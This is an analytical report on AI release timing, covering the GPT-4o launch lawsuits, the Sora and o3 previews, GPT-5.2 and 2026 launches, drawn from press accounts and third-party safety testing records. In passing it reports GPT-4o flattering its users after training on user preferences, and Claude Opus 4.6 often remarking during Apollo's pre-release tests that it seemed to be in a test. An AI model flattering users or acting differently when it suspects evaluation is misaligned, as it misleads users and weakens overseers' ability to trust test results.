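Several lawsuits claim that the rushed launch harmed people. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and Altman over his conversations with ChatGPT. Their lawyer said the case would examine whether OpenAI and Altman had rushed a dangerous product to market to win the AI race (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

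The most detailed allegations about the launch date are in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, a complaint Tech Justice Law filed for a Californian man who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. His lawyers allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, after rigorous testing. They say that Altman learned of Google's plans that spring, ordered a launch for May 13 and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. They contrast GPT-4o's one week of testing with more than six months for GPT-4.

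Other plaintiffs have made similar claims. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats, in nearly the same words, the claim that Altman compressed months of testing into a week. Florida, which sued in June 2026, also alleged that OpenAI moved the launch forward and that Altman overruled safety staff, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

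These complaints add less evidence than their number suggests. The two from Tech Justice Law share lawyers and wording, and Florida's complaint quotes the "squeezed" remark that the Washington Post had already published. The Florida Attorney General alleges everything except OpenAI's public statements "upon information and belief", which means the state believes the allegations but doesn't claim direct knowledge of them.

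The Lines complaint cites no source for the original launch date. It quotes a tester who called the shorter tests "reckless", but the quotation is from an April 2025 Financial Times article and may concern a later model. The plaintiffs blame Altman for overruling the safety staff, but Kahn and colleagues' source said Murati turned them down.

Sworn testimony has not yet filled the gap. Former executives and directors testified about OpenAI's safety practices in 2026, when Elon Musk's suit against Altman went to trial. The Lines complaint cites their testimony, including Murati's statement that Altman lied to her about a model's safety review and a former director's statement that Altman launched GPT-4 Turbo without a safety board's review. None of the testimony it cites concerns GPT-4o's launch date.

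OpenAI answered the Raine complaint in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT did not cause the teenager's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company and Altman entered a general denial, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*. A general denial disputes the allegations without offering another version of events, so it doesn't reveal when OpenAI had originally meant to launch GPT-4o. The company also said that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The one-week tests covered catastrophic risks instead, so more time for them might not have uncovered the harms that the families describe.

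No court appears to have ruled yet on why OpenAI chose May 13. Eight more states sued in October 2026, and many of the same claims are now before nine state courts, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A California court process has also combined many of the private cases. If OpenAI has to hand over internal documents about the launch in any of these cases, the original schedule could become public.

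### How long the text model waited

The final text model spent almost no time finished but unreleased. The preparedness team was still waiting for it in the weeks before the launch, and OpenAI's published risk scores are dated May 8. Even if the tests ended that day, the model had been finished for at most five days when OpenAI released it on May 13. If Kahn and colleagues' source is right that the tests were still incomplete on May 13, OpenAI released the model before it was strictly finished.

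The best evidence that OpenAI held GPT-4o back for the week of Google I/O is the earlier version it kept as a fallback. By some point in April, that version had passed the preparedness team's tests and OpenAI was willing to release it. If prices, servers and the app were ready too, the company could have launched a few weeks sooner. But it was still improving the model, which is an ordinary reason to wait, and nobody has reported that it saved the fallback version for Google's week.

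The fallback also bears on the claim that OpenAI had planned to launch much later in 2024. OpenAI had a tested text model in April, and probably had a version on a public website by the end of that month, so it doesn't seem to have been several months away from releasing one. The claim is more plausible for the voice mode, which OpenAI was still preparing in August. OpenAI may have planned to release text and voice together once both were ready, then split them when it decided to launch before Google. In that case, Google's date may have brought the text release forward by weeks and the voice announcement by months, but had little effect on when people could use the voice mode.

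## Sora and o3, shown months before release

OpenAI showed Sora, a model that makes videos from written descriptions, on February 15, 2024, the day Google announced Gemini 1.5. It released Sora to the public 298 days later. On December 20, 2024, while Google was releasing its first Gemini 2.0 models, OpenAI previewed o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It released a model called o3 117 days later. Most people could use neither Sora nor o3 on the day it was announced, whereas OpenAI had released a text model on the day it demonstrated GPT-4o's delayed voice mode.

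### Sora and Gemini 1.5 on the same day

Press timestamps suggest that Google announced Gemini 1.5 before OpenAI showed Sora. SiliconANGLE's *Google announces Gemini 1.5 for developers to experiment on* (2024) is timestamped 10:00 a.m. Eastern, and Killian's *Watch OpenAI's Sora Generate Amazingly Realistic Videos From Simple Text* (2024) is timestamped 2:45 p.m. These are the outlets' publication times, which may be hours later than the companies' own. The SiliconANGLE article quotes a press briefing, so some journalists knew about Gemini 1.5 in advance. Someone at the briefing could have told OpenAI about the model, but this is speculation.

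Google's own model was far from general release. Google (2024) invited developers to sign up for a private preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in a million tokens, or pieces of words, at once. A week earlier it had released its previous model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, to paying subscribers. According to Google's technical report, quoted by miclchen, outside testers had a February 2024 checkpoint of 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". At most two of those weeks could have been before the announcement, so testing probably continued afterwards.

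OpenAI published sample clips, a technical report and a web page. The page, *Sora*, said that the model could make videos up to a minute long and that red-teamers were getting access that day, along with some artists, designers and filmmakers. It also listed faults, such as a cookie showing no bite mark after a person bit it. OpenAI said it was sharing its research early to get outside feedback and show the public what was coming. A spokesperson stressed that the company had no plan to make Sora broadly available any time soon, according to Axios' *OpenAI joins race to make videos from text prompts* (2024).

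OpenAI could have announced Sora on almost any day, because it had no Sora customers to serve or prices to set. It would have been easy to choose the day of Google's announcement on purpose, so the matching date is almost no evidence of how close Sora was to release.

### Ten months of limited access

Between Sora's announcement and its release, more than 300 early users in over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests in nine months, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024). That is about six requests per person per day, so the model worked well enough for a small group to use it regularly.

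Cost was one reason for the wait. In March 2024 Mira Murati said Sora was still "much, much more expensive" to run than OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E. *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she said the team had concentrated on getting the best capability and would now start making Sora cheap and easy to use. So a month after announcing Sora, OpenAI had barely begun a large part of the product work.

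The videos also needed improvement. Bloomberg's reporters gave OpenAI four prompts at a private demonstration and got only two videos back because the researchers were short of time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is slow enough to grab a snack* recounts that in one video a parrot turned into a monkey. Tim Brooks, a research director on the project, said in another interview that OpenAI had no timeline for a product and that how to improve the model was "kind of an open question". The Decoder's *OpenAI's video AI Sora will not be released "anytime soon"* adds that early users wanted more control over the videos than a text prompt gave them.

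Murati also said OpenAI would not release anything unless it was confident about how it might affect the outcome of the 2024 elections. Later that year, the company attributed the delay in releasing Sora to conversations with policymakers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is stuck in research limbo*. By October, its emphasis had moved back to engineering. Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, said OpenAI had to perfect the model, prevent impersonation and "scale compute", as PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO* reported.

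OpenAI released Sora on December 9, about five weeks after the US election, but the testing dates suggest that it wasn't holding back a finished model until after the vote. Red-teamers had tried a version without product safeguards in early 2024, but they didn't start testing the product itself until September, and they continued into December. Sora could therefore have been finished for at most eight days before its release. The tests also led to changes. For example, OpenAI had to build new safeguards against sexual content after testers found that prompts with medical or science-fiction settings weakened the existing ones. The election may still have made the company less eager to hurry.

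On November 26, some of the artists published their access to Sora in protest, saying OpenAI was using them for publicity. Members of the public made clips of up to ten seconds before the company ended the access. *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) reports that a spokesperson still described Sora as a research preview that day. OpenAI released it 13 days later, so the label gave little indication of how close the product was to release.

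Meanwhile, several Chinese companies and the American startup Runway introduced video models. The Decoder thought Runway's didn't yet match what OpenAI had demonstrated in February, but OpenAI had no video product to sell for most of the year.

### The Sora that people got

OpenAI released a new version, Sora Turbo, which its *Sora is here* (2024) described as significantly faster than the model shown in February. The speeds in the table come from KrASIA's *OpenAI’s Sora is finally here, with a Turbo version to boot*.

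| | Shown in February 2024 | Released in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest video | One minute | 20 seconds |
| Reported speed | 10 seconds of work per second of video | Four 10-second videos in 72 seconds |
| Users | Red-teamers and selected artists | Adults with a ChatGPT Plus or Pro subscription, outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area |
| Safeguards | Planned | Filters, visible watermarks by default, data identifying the source |

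At the earlier speed, a one-minute video took ten minutes to make. How much faster Turbo was depends on how OpenAI ran its demonstration. If the four videos shared the same chips, each second of video took 1.8 seconds to make, more than five times as fast. If each video had its own chips, a 10-second video took 72 seconds instead of about 100, a much smaller improvement. OpenAI had also cut the maximum length by two-thirds.

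After ten months of work, OpenAI could serve Sora to only some of the people who were paying for it. The company said it was still trying to make the technology affordable for everyone. It also limited uploads of pictures of people while it worked on protections against deepfakes. First-day demand exceeded what its systems could handle, so it paused new sign-ups, according to APH Networks' *OpenAI Limits Sora Access After Higher-Than-Expected Demand*.

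### The o3 preview and its costs

OpenAI previewed o3 on the last day of "12 Days of OpenAI", a series of announcements on consecutive working days. Sora's release was the third announcement. Google's Gemini 2.0 releases gave OpenAI a reason to finish with something impressive, but the last day was already set and OpenAI needed something to announce, so the date is weak evidence of a response to Google.

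VentureBeat reported that selected outside researchers would get o3 first for safety testing. Sam Altman expected a smaller model, o3-mini, by the end of January 2025 and o3 "shortly after that".

The results were records at the time:

- On Codeforces, a competitive programming site, o3 reached a rating of 2727, against 1891 for its predecessor o1, according to Willison's notes on the livestream. OpenAI's chief scientist had a rating of 2665, Quartz reported.
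- On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, o3 beat o1 by almost 23 percentage points.
- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% to 25%, according to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*.
- On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people, o3 scored 75.7% in a cheaper setting and 87.5% in a more expensive one. GPT-4o had scored 5%.

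The ARC-AGI scores are the best documented because ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, evaluated o3 itself on 100 unpublished puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) explains that o3 generated six samples, or separate attempts, per puzzle at the cheaper setting and 1,024 at the expensive one. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the test's public training puzzles. ARC Prize couldn't tell how much this had helped because it had no version trained without those puzzles for comparison.

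The expensive setting needed about 172 times as much computing as the cheaper one. It generated 5.7 billion tokens for the 100 puzzles, or 57 million each, and took nearly 14 minutes per puzzle. Estimates of what this cost have changed several times, because OpenAI had not set a price for o3:

| When ARC Prize made the estimate | Cheaper setting, per puzzle | Expensive setting, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
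| December 2024 | About $17, on public puzzles | About $3,000 |
| March 2025, using the price of o1-pro | | Possibly $30,000 |
| December 2025, using the price of o3-pro | $26 | $4,560 |

The first figure comes from *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024), which notes a bill of $6,677 for 400 puzzles. The $3,000 and $30,000 figures come from BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. Only the assumed price per token changed, while the model's work stayed the same. These are also selling prices, so they don't show what the computing cost OpenAI. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

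### A different o3 in April

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. The company confirmed to ARC Prize that this was a different model from the one in the preview, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the changes. The released model could interpret images, while the preview had handled only text. OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI puzzles, and offered users less computing per question. OpenAI (2025) presented o3 and its companion o4-mini as its first reasoning models that could combine all of ChatGPT's tools, such as web search and file analysis.

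The released o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, compared with the preview's 76% and 88%. The Decoder headlined its comparison "OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than o3-preview", referring to artificial general intelligence. The scores don't support that conclusion, because the two models' settings are not equivalent. The released model's settings control how long it reasons, while the preview's varied the number of attempts. Less computing and less practice on the puzzles could explain much of the fall.

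ARC Prize also tried the high reasoning setting, but o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before failing or timing out. It got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because o3 tended to finish easier puzzles first, which would have inflated the score. Buyers in April could not reliably reproduce what OpenAI had demonstrated in December.

Outside testing explains little of the 117-day wait. According to miclchen, tests of o3 and o4-mini took 15 days by OpenAI's account and three weeks by METR's. OpenAI spent some of the remaining time building a different model. Its plans also changed. In February 2025 Altman said the company would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately, but he reversed that decision in April. Product decisions therefore caused some of the delay, though the public dates don't show how much.

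The o3 preview clearly showed a capability that OpenAI was withholding from customers. Some of them might have paid for the cheaper setting, which cost $26 and took just over a minute per puzzle. But the model was not finished in December, since outside safety testing was only beginning when OpenAI showed it.

### "We will pull up some releases"

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. According to Commey, DeepSeek published the weights, along with six smaller models, under the MIT licence, which lets almost anyone use and change them. R1 performed about as well as o1 for much less money. Some technology and energy shares fell sharply on January 27, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025).

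Altman replied that evening. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025) gives the full post, in which he called R1 impressive for its price, promised much better models and added, "We will pull up some releases." He was unusually direct in saying that OpenAI would release things sooner than planned because of a rival's launch. The post also implies that OpenAI had models or products close enough to release that it could move up their dates.

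OpenAI had made some of its plans public before R1 came out, so the promise can be checked against them. In December it had promised o3-mini by the end of January. On January 17, three days before R1, Altman wrote that OpenAI had finalised a version and planned to ship it in "~a couple of weeks" (Windows Central, 2025). Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes ‘o3 mini’ reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* also noted the end-of-January plan. OpenAI (2025) released the model on January 31, two weeks after Altman's post.

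| Product | Plan made public before R1 | Release | Change from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | End of January 2025 | January 31 | None |
| Deep research | No date found | Early February | Unknown |
| o3 | Shortly after o3-mini | April 16 | Later |

As far as outsiders can see, DeepSeek did not bring o3-mini's release forward. It may have kept OpenAI from delaying the release, which would be a real effect given how often the company missed its dates. Someone who had seen only R1 and then o3-mini eleven days later could easily have concluded that OpenAI had responded quickly with a model it already had ready.

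If OpenAI had finalised o3-mini on January 17, the finished model could have waited up to 14 days for release. But Altman said the company was only then beginning its release process, and he had decided to launch in ChatGPT and for developers at the same time, so product work probably remained. OpenAI's system card describes tests on a "near-final" checkpoint and on the launched one, which had small improvements from further post-training. It doesn't specify whether OpenAI made those improvements before or after Altman's post, so the finished model could have waited anywhere from zero to two weeks.

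Deep research is a better candidate for a launch that was moved up. It is a ChatGPT agent, based on o3, that searches for information and writes reports. According to *Reasoning in High Gear*, it came out days after o3-mini and soon after R1. Outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek changed the schedule, because they have no earlier date to compare. If it did, OpenAI had about two weeks to finish after R1's release, and about one week after Altman's promise, so the agent must already have been mostly built.

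Deep research also shows that OpenAI could serve a version of o3 to customers more than two months before it released the model itself, within one product where it controlled what the model did and how often people used it.

BGR guessed that o3 might be one of the releases Altman meant. It came out 75 days after o3-mini, which is hard to call "shortly after". But Altman hadn't named any products, and OpenAI may have moved up others whose dates it had never published, possibly including GPT-4.5, which came out in February. Futurism reported that a week before his promise, Altman had told followers that OpenAI had "some very cool stuff" but that they should cut their expectations a hundredfold. Both posts are consistent with OpenAI having several projects near release, but the public record doesn't confirm that it launched any of them early.

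### What a preview proves

A preview proves that a model could produce the results shown by that date, however much that cost. How much more it proves depends on who chose the tasks and how many attempts the developer made. OpenAI chose the clips on Sora's page and said it had not modified them, but it could have generated many and kept the best.

Suppose a model makes a good clip on one attempt in ten. The chance of at least one good clip in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.9^*k*, which is 96% for 30 attempts. A developer can fill a web page with good clips by making many attempts, but a customer has to pay for ten attempts, on average, to get each one. The reporters who supplied their own prompts saw a parrot become a monkey, and they learned more about the typical video than the public did from the developer's page.

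ARC Prize's tests of o3 are much stronger evidence, because OpenAI couldn't pick the 100 unpublished puzzles. They show that the ability existed in December 2024. But at the later estimate of $4,560 per puzzle, one answer at the expensive setting would have cost nearly two years of fees on ChatGPT's $200-a-month plan. OpenAI could afford to run that setting for a demonstration even if it couldn't offer it to customers.

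A launch doesn't show that a company can afford to keep running a model, either. OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), it called the model it had shown in February 2024 the "GPT‑1 moment for video", comparing it to the first and weakest of its language models. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day when OpenAI decided to shut it down. The product closed in April 2026.

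Unlike most launch dates, a preview is direct evidence that a company has a capability it hasn't released, and it lets observers measure how long the wait lasts. A company may have good commercial reasons to announce early, such as persuading customers not to buy from a rival, and those reasons can be strongest when the product is far from release. Google's announcements may have influenced when OpenAI previewed Sora and o3, but nothing in the record suggests that they affected when people could use either model.

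## Gemini 3 and OpenAI's early release of GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, the next day, and GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, on December 11. Outside testers had received the programming model two weeks before Gemini 3 came out, so the dates alone don't show that it was a response to Google. OpenAI reportedly moved up the release of GPT-5.2 because of its competitors.

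### Thirty days of launches

OpenAI had replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 on November 12, according to 9to5Mac. Elon Musk's xAI and Anthropic also released models that month. The right-hand column of the table lists events the public learned of only afterwards.

| Date | Public event | Event behind the scenes |
|---|---|---|
| November 4 | | METR gets an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| November 12 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 | |
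| November 14 | | METR sends OpenAI its preliminary report |
| November 17 | xAI releases Grok 4.1 | |
| November 18 | Google releases Gemini 3 | |
| November 19 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | |
| About November 20 | | OpenAI's research chief records a podcast interview |
| November 24 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 | |
| December 1 | The podcast comes out | Sam Altman sends his "code red" memo |
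| December 11 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 | |

Four of the nine weekdays from November 12 to November 24 were within a day of a launch by xAI, Google or Anthropic. If OpenAI had picked a weekday at random from that period, it would have had a 44% chance of appearing to respond to a rival's launch or preempt one.

### The model released a day after Gemini 3

OpenAI made GPT-5.1-Codex-Max available in its programming tool, Codex, on launch day, according to *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025). The launch was therefore a release rather than a preview.

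According to METR's published timeline of its evaluation, it received the early checkpoint on November 4 and a second one on November 7. On November 10, OpenAI answered METR's most important questions about how the company had trained and used the model. On November 11, METR learned that the second checkpoint would be the final one. The next day it heard that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14.

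When Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI had already had the final version of its model for at least 11 days and METR's preliminary findings for four. At most, OpenAI chose the release date in response to Gemini 3; it could not have built the model in response. It released the model five days after METR's preliminary report, compared with six days for GPT-5, so it may simply have released the model when it was ready.

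If OpenAI did hold the model until Google had launched, it didn't hold it for long after the outside tests. The final checkpoint was at least 12 days old on launch day, but METR collected its main results after the November 12 notice about the bug, so its testing ended at most a week before the launch. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, so the company could have corrected any wrong dates.

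The evidence doesn't rule out that OpenAI was responding to rumours about Google. In an October memo, Altman told colleagues that Google's progress could create "temporary economic headwinds" (Palazzolo, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Warns of ‘Headwinds’ From Resurgent Google*). By then, OpenAI's researchers had heard that Google had a new model that seemed to have overtaken theirs. The company therefore had at least 18 days' warning of a strong model, even if it didn't know the release date, and may have hurried its own projects.

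GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was also only a modest improvement, so it is unlikely to have been a powerful model that OpenAI was holding in reserve. METR estimated that it could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The uncertainty was large, but METR judged that the result fitted the existing trend.

### What Altman's memo ordered

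On December 1, Altman sent staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). To free up people, he delayed work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, as Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reported.

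According to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), Altman wanted to pause side projects such as Sora for eight weeks. His first priority was improving the model through "better use of user signals", which meant training it on the answers that users preferred. He said OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, where Gemini 3 had taken a large lead. Relying on user signals was a sensitive choice inside the company because it had helped make GPT-4o flatter its users.

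Altman worried about customers as much as technology. Gemini's monthly users had grown from 450 million in July to 650 million in October, while use of ChatGPT had been flat since the summer, according to Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025). OpenAI had already been on a lower level of alert, "code orange", in October.

OpenAI had also declared code reds before, so this one was less unusual than the coverage suggested. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company used the label to focus staff on one topic. *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) listed DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude among the causes of earlier code reds.

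Most of what Altman ordered was new work. If OpenAI had already had a much better model ready to release, it would have had less need to take people off its advertising business for eight weeks. But The Decoder reported that Altman also told staff a new reasoning model would come out the following week and was ahead of Gemini 3 in internal evaluations. He was evidently describing GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on the Thursday of that week.

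So the launch was already scheduled when Altman declared the code red. GPT-5.2 came out ten days later, which was enough time to move more staff and computing power onto the final preparations but not to build a model. Altman expected the code red to end with a different release, planned for January, that would have better images, faster answers and a better personality.

### How far OpenAI moved the date

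The Verge reported shortly before the launch that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved it up under pressure from competitors. BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week* repeats that account. 9to5Mac gives the new target as December 9, but OpenAI released the model two days later.

No report gives the original launch date. If OpenAI had planned to release the model by December 31, it moved the launch forward by at most 20 days. If it had planned to release it before Christmas, the change was less than two weeks. Either way, the model would have come out soon even without pressure from Google.

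Some employees asked to push the release back to improve the model, but executives overruled them, according to the Journal report that Low reposted. The sources are anonymous, but they spoke before the launch, so they weren't making excuses for a poor reception. Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, repeated earlier reporting of the request without independently confirming it. The dispute seems to have been about quality. Safety staff were short of time with GPT-4o, but nobody has reported the same for GPT-5.2.

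OpenAI denied that the memo had determined the release date. Fidji Simo, who runs its products, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that she also said the model had been in development for many months and should not be seen as a direct response to Gemini 3.

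Simo's statement can be reconciled with the news reports. If OpenAI settled the date before Altman wrote his memo, the code red didn't cause it. But Gemini 3 had already been out for 13 days when he wrote the memo, and OpenAI had known about Google's progress since October, so it had plenty of time to change the schedule before the code red. OpenAI could also have spent months building GPT-5.2 and still chosen the final date because of Google.

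OpenAI's executives said that early customers, including Notion, Box, Shopify and Zoom, had been testing the model for several weeks, so a working model existed by about the middle or end of November. Kahn took the tests to mean that OpenAI had completed the model before the code red, which probably goes too far. Companies give early customers unfinished versions to find out what to fix, and some of OpenAI's staff still wanted to improve this one.

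GPT-5.2 can't have been much more than a few months old when OpenAI released it. Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-5.2* that the model's knowledge ran to August 31, 2025, whereas that of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 stopped in September 2024. OpenAI must therefore have done at least some of the training after the end of August, which left at most 102 days to complete that training, refine and test the model, and prepare the product. OpenAI probably didn't hold the finished model for long before releasing it. The later cutoff also means that GPT-5.2 was not just an old version of GPT-5.1 under a new name.

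GPT-5.2 showed only faint signs of haste when it was released. Paying ChatGPT users and developers began getting it on launch day, though without the small, cheap "Mini" version that had accompanied GPT-5. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards as largely the same as those for the two previous models, so the company could probably reuse much of its earlier work on them. METR's list of its evaluations has no entry for GPT-5.2, and nobody else appears to have published a dated record like the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

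Altman later admitted that OpenAI had got GPT-5.2's writing quality wrong. He blamed "limited bandwidth" and said the company sometimes focused on one thing and neglected another, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI had concentrated on spreadsheets, presentations and programming. His explanation concerns priorities rather than the launch date, and it isn't clear that another two weeks would have fixed the problem. But the employees who wanted more time might have hoped to correct this sort of fault.

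GPT-5.2 is a stronger case than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of a launch that a rival changed, even though it came out 22 days later. The evidence for this comes from journalists' sources, while the release dates alone suggest that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the stronger case. OpenAI's release pace offers some support for the sources' account, since 97 days passed between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 but only 29 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

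### Mark Chen's claim about internal models

On the podcast Core Memory, Chen called Gemini 3 "a pretty good model" and said, "we have models internally that perform at the level of Gemini 3". He was pretty confident that OpenAI would release them soon and could follow them with better ones. The transcript of the episode, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), shows that he was talking about benchmarks, which he said "only tell you so much".

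The podcast came out on December 1, the day of the code red memo, but it was recorded around November 20, a couple of days after Gemini 3's release, according to the notes to Core Memory's *OpenAI's Research Chief On The Soup Wars, Poker And The Next Models*. Chen's "soon" was accurate, since OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about three weeks after he spoke and ten days after the podcast came out.

He was also right about the level. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reported that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 73 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis calculates from ten benchmarks. They also tied on the company's programming index, at 62. GPT-5.2 led on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, where it matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, against 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The independent scores are the better check, because OpenAI designed GDPval and chose to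 publicise it.

However, the claim was less dramatic than it sounded, because GPT-5.1 scored 70 on the same index. Chen was saying that OpenAI had an internal model three points better than its public one, as one would expect of a company that is always working on the next version. Some of those three points may also have come from longer reasoning, because GPT-5.2 got its score at a new "extra high" setting and GPT-5.1 at "high".

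Chen also made a broader claim, which is harder to check, that OpenAI had spent half a year strengthening its pretraining and could now compete with Gemini 3 "easily on pre-training". Palazzolo wrote at about the same time, in *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google’s Pretraining Prowess*, that OpenAI had recently struggled with pretraining. Kahn and colleagues mentioned rumours that many of the company's large pretraining runs in 2025 had produced nothing better than earlier models.

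OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 included pretraining improvements but gave no details. In a 2026 interview with TIME, Altman said that on pretraining "we fell behind where we wanted to be", according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down*. He didn't say what period he meant. A tie on benchmarks can't show whether GPT-5.2's pretraining was behind Gemini 3's, because post-training and longer reasoning also raise scores.

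It is also unclear which models Chen meant. The Information reported that in late November he told colleagues about a model codenamed Garlic, which was doing well against Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 in programming and reasoning. The Information treated Garlic as separate from the reasoning model Altman had promised for the following week, and guessed that Garlic would arrive by early 2026. But Fortune identified GPT-5.2 as Garlic, and the day before the launch Altman posted a video of himself cooking with a lot of garlic. OpenAI may have had two models at that level, or The Information may have heard about one model twice, in which case Garlic arrived sooner than its reporter had expected.

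These internal models were probably quite new when Chen spoke. In the October memo, Altman told staff that "we are catching up fast", which would be odd if OpenAI already had a model as good as Google's. He may have meant only pretraining, but the simplest reading is that OpenAI's models reached Gemini 3's level in the following weeks. If so, by December 11 OpenAI had kept models that good unreleased for perhaps one or two months, and it spent at least part of that time improving them and testing them with customers.

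Chen had a motive to reassure people, since he was speaking days after a rival's success and spent much of the interview on the fight to keep his researchers. But he and Altman gave colleagues similar accounts in private, and the release matched what he had said. He was less accurate about how OpenAI would behave. In the interview he warned against getting caught up in competition and shipping small updates just to lead for "a couple weeks or a couple months". Ten days after the interview came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 over the objections of employees who wanted more time to improve it.

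## Launches minutes or days apart in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic launched models on the same day at least twice in 2026, on February 5 and September 22. In April, OpenAI launched a model a week after Anthropic did, and on September 3 it released GPT-6 Astra a day after launches by Google and Meta. A shorter gap between launches doesn't mean that a model had been waiting longer for release. For the February and April launches, the dates of outside tests are better evidence of how long the models had been waiting.

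### Minutes apart on February 5

On February 5, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming and other computer work. OpenAI timed its announcement to coincide with Anthropic's, according to the trade-press article *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude*.

The exact launch times are uncertain. The article gives no hour, and it puts the launches on a Wednesday, although February 5 was a Thursday. Oxford e-Research Centre's *MondAI Roundup* (2026) says only that the launches came within minutes of each other, and OpenAI's post gives a date but no time. These accounts don't show which company launched first.

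To match Anthropic's launch on purpose, OpenAI had to know or correctly guess the hour. The published accounts don't explain how it found out. Any journalists who had early notice of both launches would have known that they clashed, and one of them could have revealed this by asking a careless question. Apollo Research tested both models before release, so at least one outside organisation knew that both were coming, though nothing suggests that it told either company about the other's model.

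The shared launch day is easier to explain than the shared hour. Both companies were due to run Super Bowl advertisements on Sunday, February 8, and OpenAI's was for its Codex app, so each had a reason to release a new model that week. Even if OpenAI matched Anthropic's hour on purpose, it may have chosen the day for other reasons.

Anthropic's claim to lead on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work done through a computer's command line, lasted minutes at most. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored 65.4%, against 64.7% for the best OpenAI result it could reproduce. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) gave the new model's score as 77.3%, though the two companies ran the test with different software, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Anthropic had compared Opus 4.6 with OpenAI's previous models, and OpenAI compared GPT-5.3-Codex only with its own. Neither company had results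 for the other's new model ready to publish.

### The last two weeks of testing Opus 4.6

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, Apollo received an early checkpoint on Saturday, January 24, and another on the following Monday, ten days before the launch. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that it would learn little without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time, and gave no formal assessment.

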